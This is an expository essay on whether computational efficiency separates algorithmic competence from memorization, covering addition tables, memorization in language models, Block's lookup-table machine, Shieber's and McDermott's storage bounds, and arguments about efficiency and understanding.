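# Does Computational Efficiency Separate Competence from Memorization in Neural Networks?

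## Lookup tables, algorithms and memorized answers

A lookup table stores input-output pairs and answers a question by finding the input and returning its paired output. An algorithm is a finite procedure that computes the answer for every input in a domain, including inputs nobody has listed. The two can give identical answers while needing very different amounts of memory and computation, and some philosophers and computer scientists base an argument on this difference. A table that covered a wide enough range of questions would be too large to exist. They infer that a system of modest size that answers those questions correctly must use an algorithm, and some add that it must understand the subject. Early cases came from thought experiments, such as the philosopher Ned Block's machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. The same argument is now relevant to language models,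 whose correct answers may come from a general method or from stored text.

### Addition by table and by rule

Addition shows most plainly how much storage a lookup table needs. There are 10ⁿ numbers of n digits, if 007 counts as a three-digit number, so a table of the sums of all pairs needs 10²ⁿ entries. That is 100 entries for single digits, 10,000 for two-digit numbers and 10²⁰ for ten-digit numbers. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) put a table of 10²⁰ entries at the limit of what anyone could then build.

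The carrying rule that children learn at school needs only the 100 single-digit sums and a short instruction. Starting with the rightmost column, the child adds the digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries the 1 if there is one. For 478 + 356, the columns give 14, then 12 + 1 = 13, then 7 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834. The instruction stays the same length however many digits the numbers have, but each extra digit adds a column of work, so the time is proportional to the number of digits, n.

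Once the table exists, a single lookup returns the sum of two ten-digit numbers faster than the carrying rule, which has to go through ten columns. The lookup takes constant time only if each memory access counts as a single step, since the machine must still read every digit to find the right entry. The table also takes more space than the rule, so calling a system "efficient" means little without naming the resource.

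Most people who do arithmetic combine an algorithm with a lookup table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) describes a child multiplying 771 by 81. The child works out 771 × 1 = 771 and 771 × 8 = 6,168, puts a zero on the end of the second result to get 61,680, and adds 771 to get 62,451. This procedure is an algorithm, but it uses a lookup table for products such as 7 × 8, which the child knows by heart. A child who had memorized every product of numbers of up to three digits could skip the procedure. An IBM computer from 1959 also combined the two methods. It had no circuit for adding and looked up each digit sum in a 100-digit table in its memory.

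Levesque points out that the stored part can be of almost any size. A person could add the digits two at a time with a memorized 100 × 100 table, or ten at a time with a table of 10²⁰ entries. For two ten-digit numbers, memory and time trade against each other like this:

| Digits handled per step | Entries in the stored table | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 2 |
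| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1 |

The bottom row is a pure lookup table, yet on this scale it differs from the others only in degree. Levesque distinguishes it by its lack of a general competence. Someone who adds five digits at a time can add hundred-digit numbers with the same table and carrying instruction, while someone who has memorized only the sums of all ten-digit pairs has no procedure for eleven digits. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Artificial Addition*, makes the point with a parable about a world whose pocket calculators hold a giant table of sums for numbers up to one hundred and return an error for 200 + 200. He observes that real processors escape this limit because they treat a number as an ordered structure and not as an opaque label. The carrying rule can be short for the same reason, since a sum depends in an orderly way on the digits of the numbers being added. Telephone numbers have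 no such relation to names, so no rule can replace the directory.

### Growth and description length

Adding one digit to both numbers makes the table 100 times larger but gives the carrying rule only one more column to process. The table grows exponentially, meaning that each added unit of input length multiplies the resources needed. Growth is polynomial when it stays below some fixed power of the length, such as n² or n³. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) notes that written multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Doubling the number of digits therefore takes about four times as many steps, whereas it squares the number of entries in a table.

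Computer scientists generally call polynomial algorithms efficient and exponential ones inefficient. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but he defends the convention because it has matched practical experience very often. The convention concerns growth, so it is little help in judging a single small case. Addition tables grow exponentially with the number of digits, for example, but the table for single-digit sums needs almost no storage or time.

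Description length is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write down a program, a model or a dataset. The full addition table for ten-digit numbers takes about 34 bits per sum, or some 3.4 × 10²¹ bits in total. A program for the carrying rule takes perhaps a few thousand bits, and adding a loop lets it print the whole table, so the table has a short description despite its size. By contrast, a list of random telephone numbers has no description much shorter than the list itself.

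### What a neural network stores

Anyone can tell a printed table from a written rule by looking, but looking at a neural network doesn't show which of the two it is using. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, and each setting of the parameters gives a different function from inputs to outputs. During training, a program searches for a good setting by adjusting the parameters in small steps so that the outputs come closer to the answers in the training data. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The same parameters hold whatever the model has stored of particular texts and whatever general procedures it has acquired.

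Researchers train a network to have low error on its training data so that it will have low error on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the standard account using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The share of training images that a network misclassifies is its empirical error. The probability that it misclassifies a new image from the same source is its true risk, and the network generalizes well when the gap between the two is small. Researchers can't calculate the true risk directly because they don't know the full distribution of images. They estimate it with a held-out test, which measures the network's error on examples kept out of training.

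The estimate is good only for inputs from the same source. Test inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs are out-of-distribution, and a low held-out error does not guarantee a low error on them. A network trained on sums of three-digit numbers may pass a held-out test of other three-digit sums and still fail on sums of ten-digit numbers.

### Three things called memorization

Memorization here means storing information about particular training examples that the general pattern would not provide. Researchers use the word for at least three findings, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

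Verbatim recall is the exact reproduction of training text. The usual test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a passage counts as memorized if the model receives 32 tokens and produces the next 32 exactly, taking the most probable token each time. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced near-verbatim blocks of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* as long as 9,070 words, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced blocks as long as 821 words. General knowledge of English could not yield thousands of words in the right order. Short matches are weaker evidence, since a model that can count will correctly continue a list of consecutive numbers whether or not it has stored that list. Failure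 to recall a passage also doesn't show that the model kept nothing from it. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), models very often learn a fact or a style without being able to reproduce any document that contains it.

A second use of the word comes from an experiment with arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 images with random ones, so that a cat might be labeled "truck", and left the training settings unchanged. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on test images was 90 percent, the same as guessing among ten classes. No pattern connected images to labels, so the networks had to store the pairings one by one. Perfect training accuracy therefore does not show whether a network has learned anything general, since modern networks, as Sterkenburg and colleagues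 stress, often fit genuine training data perfectly and still generalize well.

Matching a new question to a similar stored one is harder to classify. A programming test may ask for a function that flattens a nested list, while the training data contain a function that does the same job with different names and code. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such pairs semantic duplicates, and a search for copied strings would miss them. They gave the language model Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions and by about as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the extra training. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, but the comparison is weak because the model had scored near chance there from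 the start. Other researchers often call such effects memorization, but Spiesberger and colleagues prefer "shallow generalization" because the gains extend beyond the duplicated questions.

### Right answers, algorithms and understanding

When people dispute whether a system "really" adds, reads or diagnoses, they conflate three questions. Are its answers right across a stated domain? Does an algorithm produce them? Does the system understand what it is doing?

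Competence means reliably giving right answers across a stated domain, however the system produces them. A complete table of two-digit sums is therefore competent on two-digit sums, while a tired pupil who uses the right algorithm but gets several answers wrong is not. Between tables and algorithms lie heuristics, rules that give the right answer on only part of a domain. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) described one in *Learning to Execute*, where they trained a network to predict the output of short computer programs. They noted that the network might have memorized all sums of two-digit numbers and then added longer numbers in two-digit blocks without carrying between the blocks. This method gives the right sum for about half of random four-digit pairs, and its wrong answers usually have a single wrong digit. On ten-digit numbers it succeeds about 6 percent of the time. Adding one instruction,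 to carry between blocks, turns the heuristic into Levesque's two-digits-at-a-time algorithm, which uses the same stored table and is correct at any length. Zaremba and Sutskever could not tell how far their network relied on memorization, because their training and test problems came from the same distribution.

We also can't tell from a good score how a system will behave on the next case. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who consults a model about an unusual patient. The model could score 95 percent on a test of medical diagnosis while relying heavily on shortcuts, and the doctor cannot pick out the relevantly similar past cases without already knowing the disease. To justify trusting the new answer, the doctor would need some fact about the process that produced it.

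Understanding is the most contested of the three, partly because it has no agreed definition, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have. Queloz and Beckmann tie understanding to internal organization, requiring that the model contain sound mechanisms for the task and use them reliably, and that these mechanisms control the output. Each meaning calls for different evidence. Broad testing could establish functional understanding, which is close to competence. Queloz and Beckmann's account requires examining the inside of the network. It is not obvious that either tests or a full map of the mechanism would be enough to establish experiential understanding.

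Levesque describes a person who has never heard of addition but follows the carrying procedure from a booklet, perhaps with unfamiliar symbols in place of digits. Levesque holds that this person knows how to add without knowing that the procedure is addition. Anyone who thinks that understanding a sum requires some grasp of what numbers are will disagree, but both sides accept that the answers are right and that an algorithm produces them.

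A network's parameters are not labelled as a table or a rule, so researchers look for measurable signs of which one it uses. They compare the network's capacity, the largest number of bits about its training data that it can store, with the size of the table its answers would require. They also use formal measures of compression, which is how briefly data can be described using the model. Other signs are how long the system takes on harder inputs and its sample efficiency, meaning how few examples it needs to reach a given level of skill. Researchers also test the system on unfamiliar problems, but they must first rule out contamination, the presence of the test questions or close copies of them in the training data.

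## Why a table of every conversation cannot be built

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that a lookup table could in principle pass. In a remark quoted by Shieber (2007) in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, they imagined a machine whose designers had fixed a reply in advance for anything a judge could type. They thought it would meet Turing's criterion without doing what people ordinarily mean by thinking.

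### Block's machine

Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes how the machine would work. Suppose the test lasts an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and a large enough team of programmers could in principle list all those in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. To keep the replies in character, the programmers could write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

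In a second version, the machine stores a tree with one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point. Either version can reply sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The machine is now widely called Blockhead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that people often describe it as a decisive objection to the claim that passing Turing's test is logically sufficient for intelligence.

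The programmers must know in advance how long the test will last. Some readers will object that a proper test would have no fixed limit, but Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

A different response is that nobody could build the machine. This is the first half of the argument from efficiency, and it runs as follows:

1. A table that covers every conversation up to a given length grows exponentially with that length.
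2. Beyond quite a short length, no physical system can hold the table.
3. The system being tested can reply sensibly in any conversation of some greater length.
4. Therefore the system does not take its replies from such a table.

The conclusion leaves open how the system works. The system might run an algorithm, follow a collection of heuristics, or combine rules with smaller tables.

### How fast the table grows

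Block made a rough count under Objection 6. He used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour-long test contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Each additional sentence multiplies the total by 10¹⁵, so a second hour squares it.

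The tree is smaller because it holds one reply to each of the judge's remarks instead of every sensible reply, so only the judge's sentences create new branches. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, then by Block's figures, the tree has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is still far too many to build.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) makes a separate estimate with looser limits on what the judge may type, allowing 500 characters per turn. With 95 printable characters, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. Restricting the judge to 10,000 common words, plus a few invented words and punctuation marks, reduces the number to about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. McDermott puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵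 meters, and physicists do not expect to be able to store information at any finer scale, so the replies to the judge's opening message alone would not fit in the observable universe. Fifty exchanges give more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ positions in the tree (McDermott prints the lower figure of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰).

The two estimates are thousands of orders of magnitude apart, mainly because McDermott's judge can type up to 85 words at a turn and Block's can type only 20. This difference doesn't affect the argument, because the number of branches grows exponentially under either set of assumptions.

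A programmer might try to save space by merging branches. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name ten minutes later. A complete table needs one set of branches for Pradeep, another for Michio and another for every other possible name. A program that can store the name and copy it into a later reply needs only one set. McDermott forbids such devices because a program that uses enough of them to become small is no longer a table, and its author is doing ordinary research in artificial intelligence. The same objection applies to Block's suggestion of combining a few small trees with conversational tricks. McDermott adds that devices like the stored name would barely reduce a number this large anyway.

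### How much of the table the universe could hold

Block and McDermott fixed the length of the conversation and counted the entries a table would need. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, instead calculated how long a conversation a fixed amount of storage could cover.

People speak at about 200 words per minute, and Shieber takes English to carry about five bits per word. A conversation therefore produces about 16.7 bits per second, a rate he calls β. The five bits account for some words being much more likely than others in a given place. If all the words in a 10,000-word vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry more than 13 bits. Shieber's figure also fits the one Block borrowed, since twenty words at five bits each give 2¹⁰⁰ possible sentences, or about 10³⁰.

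After t seconds there are about 2^(βt) different conversations, and the table needs at least one bit for each. A sphere of radius r holds αr³ bits, where α is the storage density multiplied by 4π/3. The table fits only if 2^(βt) is no larger than αr³, so the longest conversation it can cover is

t = log₂(αr³) / β.

The logarithm keeps t small. A sphere with ten times the radius has a thousand times the storage, but this adds only about ten bits to log₂(αr³), or 0.6 seconds of conversation.

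Shieber first supposes that the universe is a memory with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube one Planck length on each side. He sets its radius at the distance light travels in about 6.9 billion years, half the age of the universe. A table stored in this memory could cover 36.6 seconds of conversation.

Even the 36.6-second limit is too high, because a reply stored billions of light-years away could not arrive during the test. In 36.6 seconds, a signal can reach the judge only from within 36.6 light-seconds. A sphere of that size holds a table for only 27.2 seconds of talk, so the usable sphere is smaller still. Repeating the calculation converges on 27.1 seconds. This limit depends only on storage density, the speed of light and the rate of speech, not on the age or size of the universe. If a signal has to travel to the stored reply and back, the limit falls to 26.9 seconds.

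Shieber's calculations for other machines give the following limits. The word counts assume 200 words per minute.

| Storage | Longest conversation | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole universe, one bit per Planck volume, no signal delay | 36.6 seconds | 122 |
| The same, in a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds | 124 |
| One bit per Planck volume, with signal delay | 27.1 seconds | 90 |
| Sphere the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds | 84 |
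| Sphere one mile in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds | 77 |
| Sphere one mile in radius, one terabit per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds | 19 |

Only the bottom row uses a density that resembles real hardware. At that density, a machine two miles across could cover a single sentence of ordinary length. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a plain summary of the paper, puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds". Shieber concludes that an exchange this short is not a Turing test.

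If the two sides talk equally, a tree could handle a conversation about twice as long as these limits allow, because it stores one reply to each remark and only the judge's words multiply its size. The limit would then be about a minute in the best case with signal delay, and eleven seconds for the mile-radius machine at a terabit per cubic centimeter.

Large errors in the physics would not change the result much either. In the 2007 paper, Shieber used a cruder limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits for the universe, enough for a table of conversations about 140 words long. He then considered the possibility that this estimate was too low by a thousand orders of magnitude. A universe that could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would hold a table for conversations of about 800 words, still less than five minutes of talk.

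### Adding twenty numbers

These estimates all depend on how varied English is, and Block's programmers must also decide which replies are sensible. Levesque avoided both difficulties by replacing conversation with addition. In his thought experiment, a person who can't add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person passes back the sum, which has at most twelve digits.

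Levesque describes two books that would produce the right answers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and eventually reaches the page where the sum is printed. Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque assumes the universe has 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sums.

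Sorting the twenty numbers first, since their order doesn't affect the sum, would divide the number of entries by at most 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and leave more than 10¹⁸¹. If only part of the book were printed, with 10²⁰ entries, roughly the largest store that Levesque thought possible in 2009, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is a pamphlet that explains the carrying rule, adapted to columns of twenty digits. It contains only the table of single-digit sums and four short procedures, and the person in the room could memorize it in an afternoon.

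The question takes up less than a page, but it is already too much for any possible table. Levesque also claims that, without a table, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, which he is willing to call addition. That is plausible for sums because we know the short methods and can see what they have in common. Nobody has a comparable list of ways to hold a conversation, and Levesque concedes that "we can only wave our hands" about a book for conversation.

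### From a sample of answers to a general capacity

The argument so far assumes that the system can reply sensibly in *any* conversation of a certain length, but a judge sees only the conversation that takes place. A machine that happened to have stored the right replies to the questions asked would also pass, and its table would be no longer than the transcript. To rule out a table, the judge has to know that the machine would also have replied sensibly to other questions.

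To find this out, Shieber's 2007 paper uses the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a verifier becomes convinced of a claim by putting random challenges to a prover. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures, meaning that no relabeling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which it was. If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue, so the prover has to guess, with an even chance of being right in each round and a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of getting through k rounds.

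Shieber treats the Turing test similarly, though by analogy and not as a formal interactive proof. He compares it to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region of unknown size. If three of four darts land in the red, the region may still be small. On a board that is exactly half red, at least three of four darts land in the red 31 percent of the time. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region almost certainly covers more than half the board.

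Instead of throwing darts, the judge draws k test inputs at random from all possible inputs. Shieber says a machine has a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible inputs, and he sets the pass mark at three quarters of the inputs drawn. The danger is a false positive, in which a machine below the one-half threshold passes by luck.

A machine right at the threshold should fail about k/2 of the tests, and to pass it must fail no more than k/4, half the expected number. The Chernoff bound, a standard result, limits the chance of this to e^(−μδ²/2), where μ is the expected number of failures and δ is the proportion by which the actual number falls short of it. With μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2, this comes to e^(−k/16). A weaker machine has even less chance of passing.

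The bound is about 1 in 500 with 100 tests, about 1 in 140 million with 300 (although Shieber's paper gives 1 in 10¹⁰), and about 1 in 10²⁷ with 1,000. The thresholds can also be changed. If a judge requires a machine to handle 80 percent of inputs and believes that people handle only 85 percent, the pass mark could be 82.5 percent, and the bound becomes e^(−k/640). The judge would need forty times as many tests for the same confidence, but the chance of error still falls exponentially as tests are added.

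Together with the storage limits, this result implies that a machine that passes many randomly chosen tests, each a minute or two long, almost certainly does not work from a table of conversations. Covering only half of all conversations would reduce the required log₂(αr³) by one bit, which would let the table handle conversations 0.06 seconds longer.

The calculated bound applies to a pool of questions from which the judge draws at random, but human judges do not choose questions that way. They ask about the weather, their names and whatever they have heard that machines find hard. A modest table might cover much of a pool this narrow. Shieber replies that a judge who adapts each test to the earlier answers can in theory expose a fraud faster than random sampling would, but this assumes that the judge is trying to expose it. Shieber gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which the questioner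 keeps to topics that the programmers prepared. To an onlooker, the transcript looks the same as that of an honest test, so only the person who chose the questions has good evidence from it.

A machine can also pass a Turing test without a table or any ability of its own. Shieber prints a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Block similarly describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters simultaneously and copies each one's moves against the other. The storage argument doesn't exclude such relays, so a judge has to check that the machine has no outside help.

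### Finite tables and lower bounds

Aaronson also used the same table against an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose. Penrose had claimed, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that a computer following fixed formal rules can never prove that those rules are consistent, while human mathematicians can see that they are by a kind of intuition. He concluded that no computer could simulate a human mathematician.

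Aaronson starts from the fact that people judge one another to be conscious after exchanging very little information. He caps a conversation at a generous 10²⁰ bits and imagines a table that lists every possible history of a conversation with a given person, together with what that person would do next. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, and a computer can in principle calculate any function that a finite table defines. So no theorem about what computers cannot compute, including Gödel's, can show that a computer must fail the Turing test.

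Penrose replied that a computer might print true theorems by chance, without understanding any of them. Aaronson thinks Penrose thereby gives up his original claim, that people can do some task computers can't, and goes back to judging machines by their internal workings. He thinks Penrose had a better option, which was to claim that any program able to pass the Turing test must use time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. In that case, the giant table would be about as efficient as any program could be, and no computer in the universe could simulate a person.

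Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim, and he warns that even if it were true, there would be little hope of proving it. Counting the entries in a table is easy because the table is one particular program, but a lower bound has to cover every program that does the job, including those nobody has thought of. Aaronson noted in 2011 that mathematicians could not prove even P ≠ NP, the conjecture that for some problems a computer can check solutions in polynomial time but cannot find them in polynomial time.

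The warning also applies to anyone who wants to extend the efficiency argument beyond tables. The storage estimates show only that one unintelligent program, the lookup table, is too large to exist. Proving that every collection of heuristics good enough to pass the test is also too large would require the kind of lower bound that Aaronson considers out of reach.

### Logical and physical possibility

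Block accepted from the start that his machine might be impossible to build. He replies to Objection 6 that the machine's size does not matter, because he is attacking a definition. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition by pointing this out, without offering a better one. Likewise, if intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent in any situation we can describe without contradiction. An unintelligent machine with that capacity therefore refutes the definition, even if the machine could exist only in a universe unlike ours.

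Block also doubted that physics rules the machine out. He wrote that nothing in contemporary physics prevents matter in some part of the universe from being infinitely divisible, and that the whole table might fit there into something the size of a human head. Shieber answers with the holographic principle, a result from theoretical quantum gravity, which limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely matter divides. Under this principle, the universe can hold only about 10¹²⁰ bits. In his 2014 calculation, the revised limit, which accounts for signal delay, is about 18 seconds of conversation.

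Block also argues that the definition cannot be rescued by treating it as a law of human psychology instead of a truth about the meaning of "intelligence". This argument holds whether or not our physics allows the machine. The laws that limit storage belong to physics, so we can imagine a world with different physics in which the machine exists and human psychology works exactly as it does here. The supposed psychological law would be false in that world. He also argues that adding a ban on exponential growth to the definition would concede his main point, that internal processing matters.

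Whether this counts against Turing depends on what he was claiming. McDermott reports an argument by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. They read him as claiming only that a machine that does well in the test does in fact think, and they argue that an example that cannot exist in the actual world does not refute that claim. McDermott agrees that Turing was not defining anything, and quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass was "not the same" as asking whether machines think. But McDermott does not see why bringing in other possible worlds makes a difference.

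Copeland and Proudfoot's point seems right for judging real machines. A judge who wants to know how an actual system produces its answers can ignore any mechanism that would not fit in the universe. This doesn't undermine Block's conclusion, which was about a definition and which Shieber accepts. But Shieber denies that the mere possibility of the table gives anyone a reason to doubt a machine that has passed a long and unrestricted test. He also makes clear that he has not shown such a machine to be intelligent. His argument removes one objection to the Turing test, and he leaves open that another might succeed.

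## Whether a small program that behaves well must understand

Suppose a program fits on a laptop and can hold sensible conversations for an hour. A table of all such conversations wouldn't fit on the laptop, so the program isn't using one. Some people also conclude that it understands what it is talking about.

This conclusion became popular as a reply to the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The answers look like a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running such a program would not understand Chinese either. Aaronson describes a common response that when we hear the story, we tend to imagine a simple rulebook, much like a giant table, and no such table could exist. If we instead imagine a compact, efficient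 program, we have to explain how something so small can reply to so much. The explanation will have to include representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning.

The first step of this response is sound. A program with far fewer parts than there are conversations must reuse the same parts in many of them. It can't store a separate reply for every conversation about rain, so it must use what it stores about rain in conversations about gardens, umbrellas and cricket. A program that stores such information once, and combines it to answer questions nobody foresaw, does much of what we ordinarily mean by having concepts and reasoning with them.

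But even simple programs reuse their parts. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. Block describes a version two hundred lines long. It searched for keywords, so a remark about the user's father would bring up a stock question about fathers. A few rules covered an endless variety of remarks, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately. ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it, so it is not a counterexample to a claim about programs that behave well. But it does show that small size and reuse are weak evidence that a program has concepts, unless the program also behaves well over a wide range. Nobody has proved that a large collection of equally shallow rules could not produce such wide-ranging good behavior.

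Aaronson points out that if the response to Searle were right, a table of exponential size would not be sentient, but a program of polynomial size that gave exactly the same replies would be, because its size grows more slowly. He finds the idea flattering to complexity theorists but is reluctant to take a position on it.

That caution seems justified. A growth rate describes how the resources a method needs increase as its inputs get longer, but a conversation has a definite length. Whether a machine understood a particular remark should not depend on how much memory a larger machine would need for a longer conversation. Aaronson also notes that human conversational capacity is finite, so it is unclear whether a Turing test of unlimited length makes sense.

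### A ban on exponential growth

In Objection 8 of his paper, Block considers a proposal to add efficiency to the definition of intelligence. He cites the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought that an intelligent system has to avoid an "exponential explosion of search". Under the amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies by a method that avoids this explosion. Block credits the objection to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who later argued that intelligence also requires speed. McDermott mentions a similar proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek, who wanted candidates in a Turing test to be of reasonable size, so that they would have to compress their information about the world.

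Block first replies that anyone who adopts the amendment has accepted psychologism, the view he was defending. Psychologism holds that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two machines could reply identically to every possible remark while only one of them avoided exponential growth. If only that one counts as intelligent, the definition is no longer behavioral.

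This is a good reply to a behaviorist, but not to someone who treats a machine's small size as evidence about its processing. On that view, however, a machine is intelligent because of its processing, not its size.

Block then asks what "averting" an explosion means. It could mean postponing the explosion, so that the method still grows exponentially but the task is short enough for the available resources. Block says his table, or some variant of it, might then count as intelligent, since it might last through a reasonable test. Averting could instead mean avoiding exponential growth altogether, but that definition might exclude people. A chess player who considers three replies to every move has 81 lines to examine at a depth of four moves and 59,049 at a depth of ten. The player copes by stopping early, and much human thinking may work the same way.

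The first half of this dilemma is weaker than Block thought. Physical limits on storage stop an exhaustive table after about a minute of conversation at best, so it can't postpone the explosion long enough. A definition could set a fixed limit, such as the storage capacity of a human brain, that admits people and excludes the table. But this limit would still admit Block's variants, which combine smaller trees with tricks like ELIZA's. It would also make intelligence depend on an arbitrary number, since a machine slightly over the limit would fail to qualify even if it worked in the same way as one under it.

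### Simulating a person's particles

Block's last objection is that the ban is ad hoc, because it removes one counterexample without ruling out others. He describes three machines that might get around it.

The first machine simulates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. It starts with the particles' positions, velocities and charges, and Block assumes Newtonian physics for simplicity. The machine then calculates how the particles respond to whatever reaches the senses, including light from the screen that shows the judge's questions. A robot carries out the calculated movements of the typing fingers, so it would answer any question as the person would. Yet Block says that when the person does philosophy, the machine is only "computing elementary particle trajectories".

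The machine would be enormous, but its memory need not grow with the conversation. An adult body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁸ protons, neutrons and electrons. At 200 bits each, the starting description would take about 10³¹ bits, far more than any computer holds but negligible beside Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The work would grow in proportion to the conversation's length, because a second hour would mean solving the same equations for another hour. Block concedes that such calculations may always be beyond any computer, even assuming Newtonian physics. He therefore adds a machine that simulates the person's neurons and another that applies a complete psychological theory of the person, and he considers both more likely to be possible.

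Block illustrates the psychological version with a robot that has a tiny person in its head. This person knows only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing how your mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favorite philosopher is, the person works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and makes the robot produce it, without understanding the question or the answer. Block thinks the robot simulates your thoughts without having them, and he sees no reason to think a computer doing the same job would have them either.

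These cases don't prove that an efficient machine can lack understanding. Block calls his machines only "arguably" unintelligent, says his argument is incomplete, and accepts in a note that intuitions about such examples are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that a molecule-sized person inside a human brain would see only bouncing molecules and might think it absurd that they amounted to anyone's experience. A particle simulation contains a detailed counterpart of the simulated person's brain, and many people would say it contains the brain's thoughts too. Their reason would be that the simulation reproduces the brain's organization, not that its memory stays the same size, so the ban on exponential growth doesn't help settle the disagreement.

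### A table made from an intelligent program

McDermott argues that even the giant table might be intelligent. He assumes that a computer program could one day model a person's mind accurately, except perhaps for conscious experience. If so, a model of Block's Aunt Bertha would have beliefs and intentions, and McDermott shows how to turn the model into a table without changing any of its replies.

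The model works in a loop. It reads the judge's message, works out a reply from its stored knowledge, updates that knowledge and waits for the next message. McDermott converts the loop in these steps:

1. The judge can type only about 10³⁶⁷ different messages, so the program gets a separate branch for each one, with its own copy of the code for working out a reply.
2. Within a branch, the message and Aunt Bertha's knowledge are both fixed. The reply can therefore be worked out in advance, and a command to print it replaces the code. If the program needs a random number, that too is drawn in advance.
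3. The same steps are applied to the judge's second message, which gives (10³⁶⁷)² branches, and so on until the hour is used up.
4. Rearranging the branches gives a list of instructions of the form "if the judge has said this, print that", which amounts to a lookup table.

Compilers, which prepare software to run on a computer, make similar changes on a small scale. They may write out several rounds of a loop in full, which makes a program longer but faster. McDermott asks at what point in the conversion Aunt Bertha's model stops being intelligent, and he finds no plausible place to draw the line. He also rejects the comparison with someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, because it treats the small lookup routine as the person. He thinks we should consider the table as a whole.

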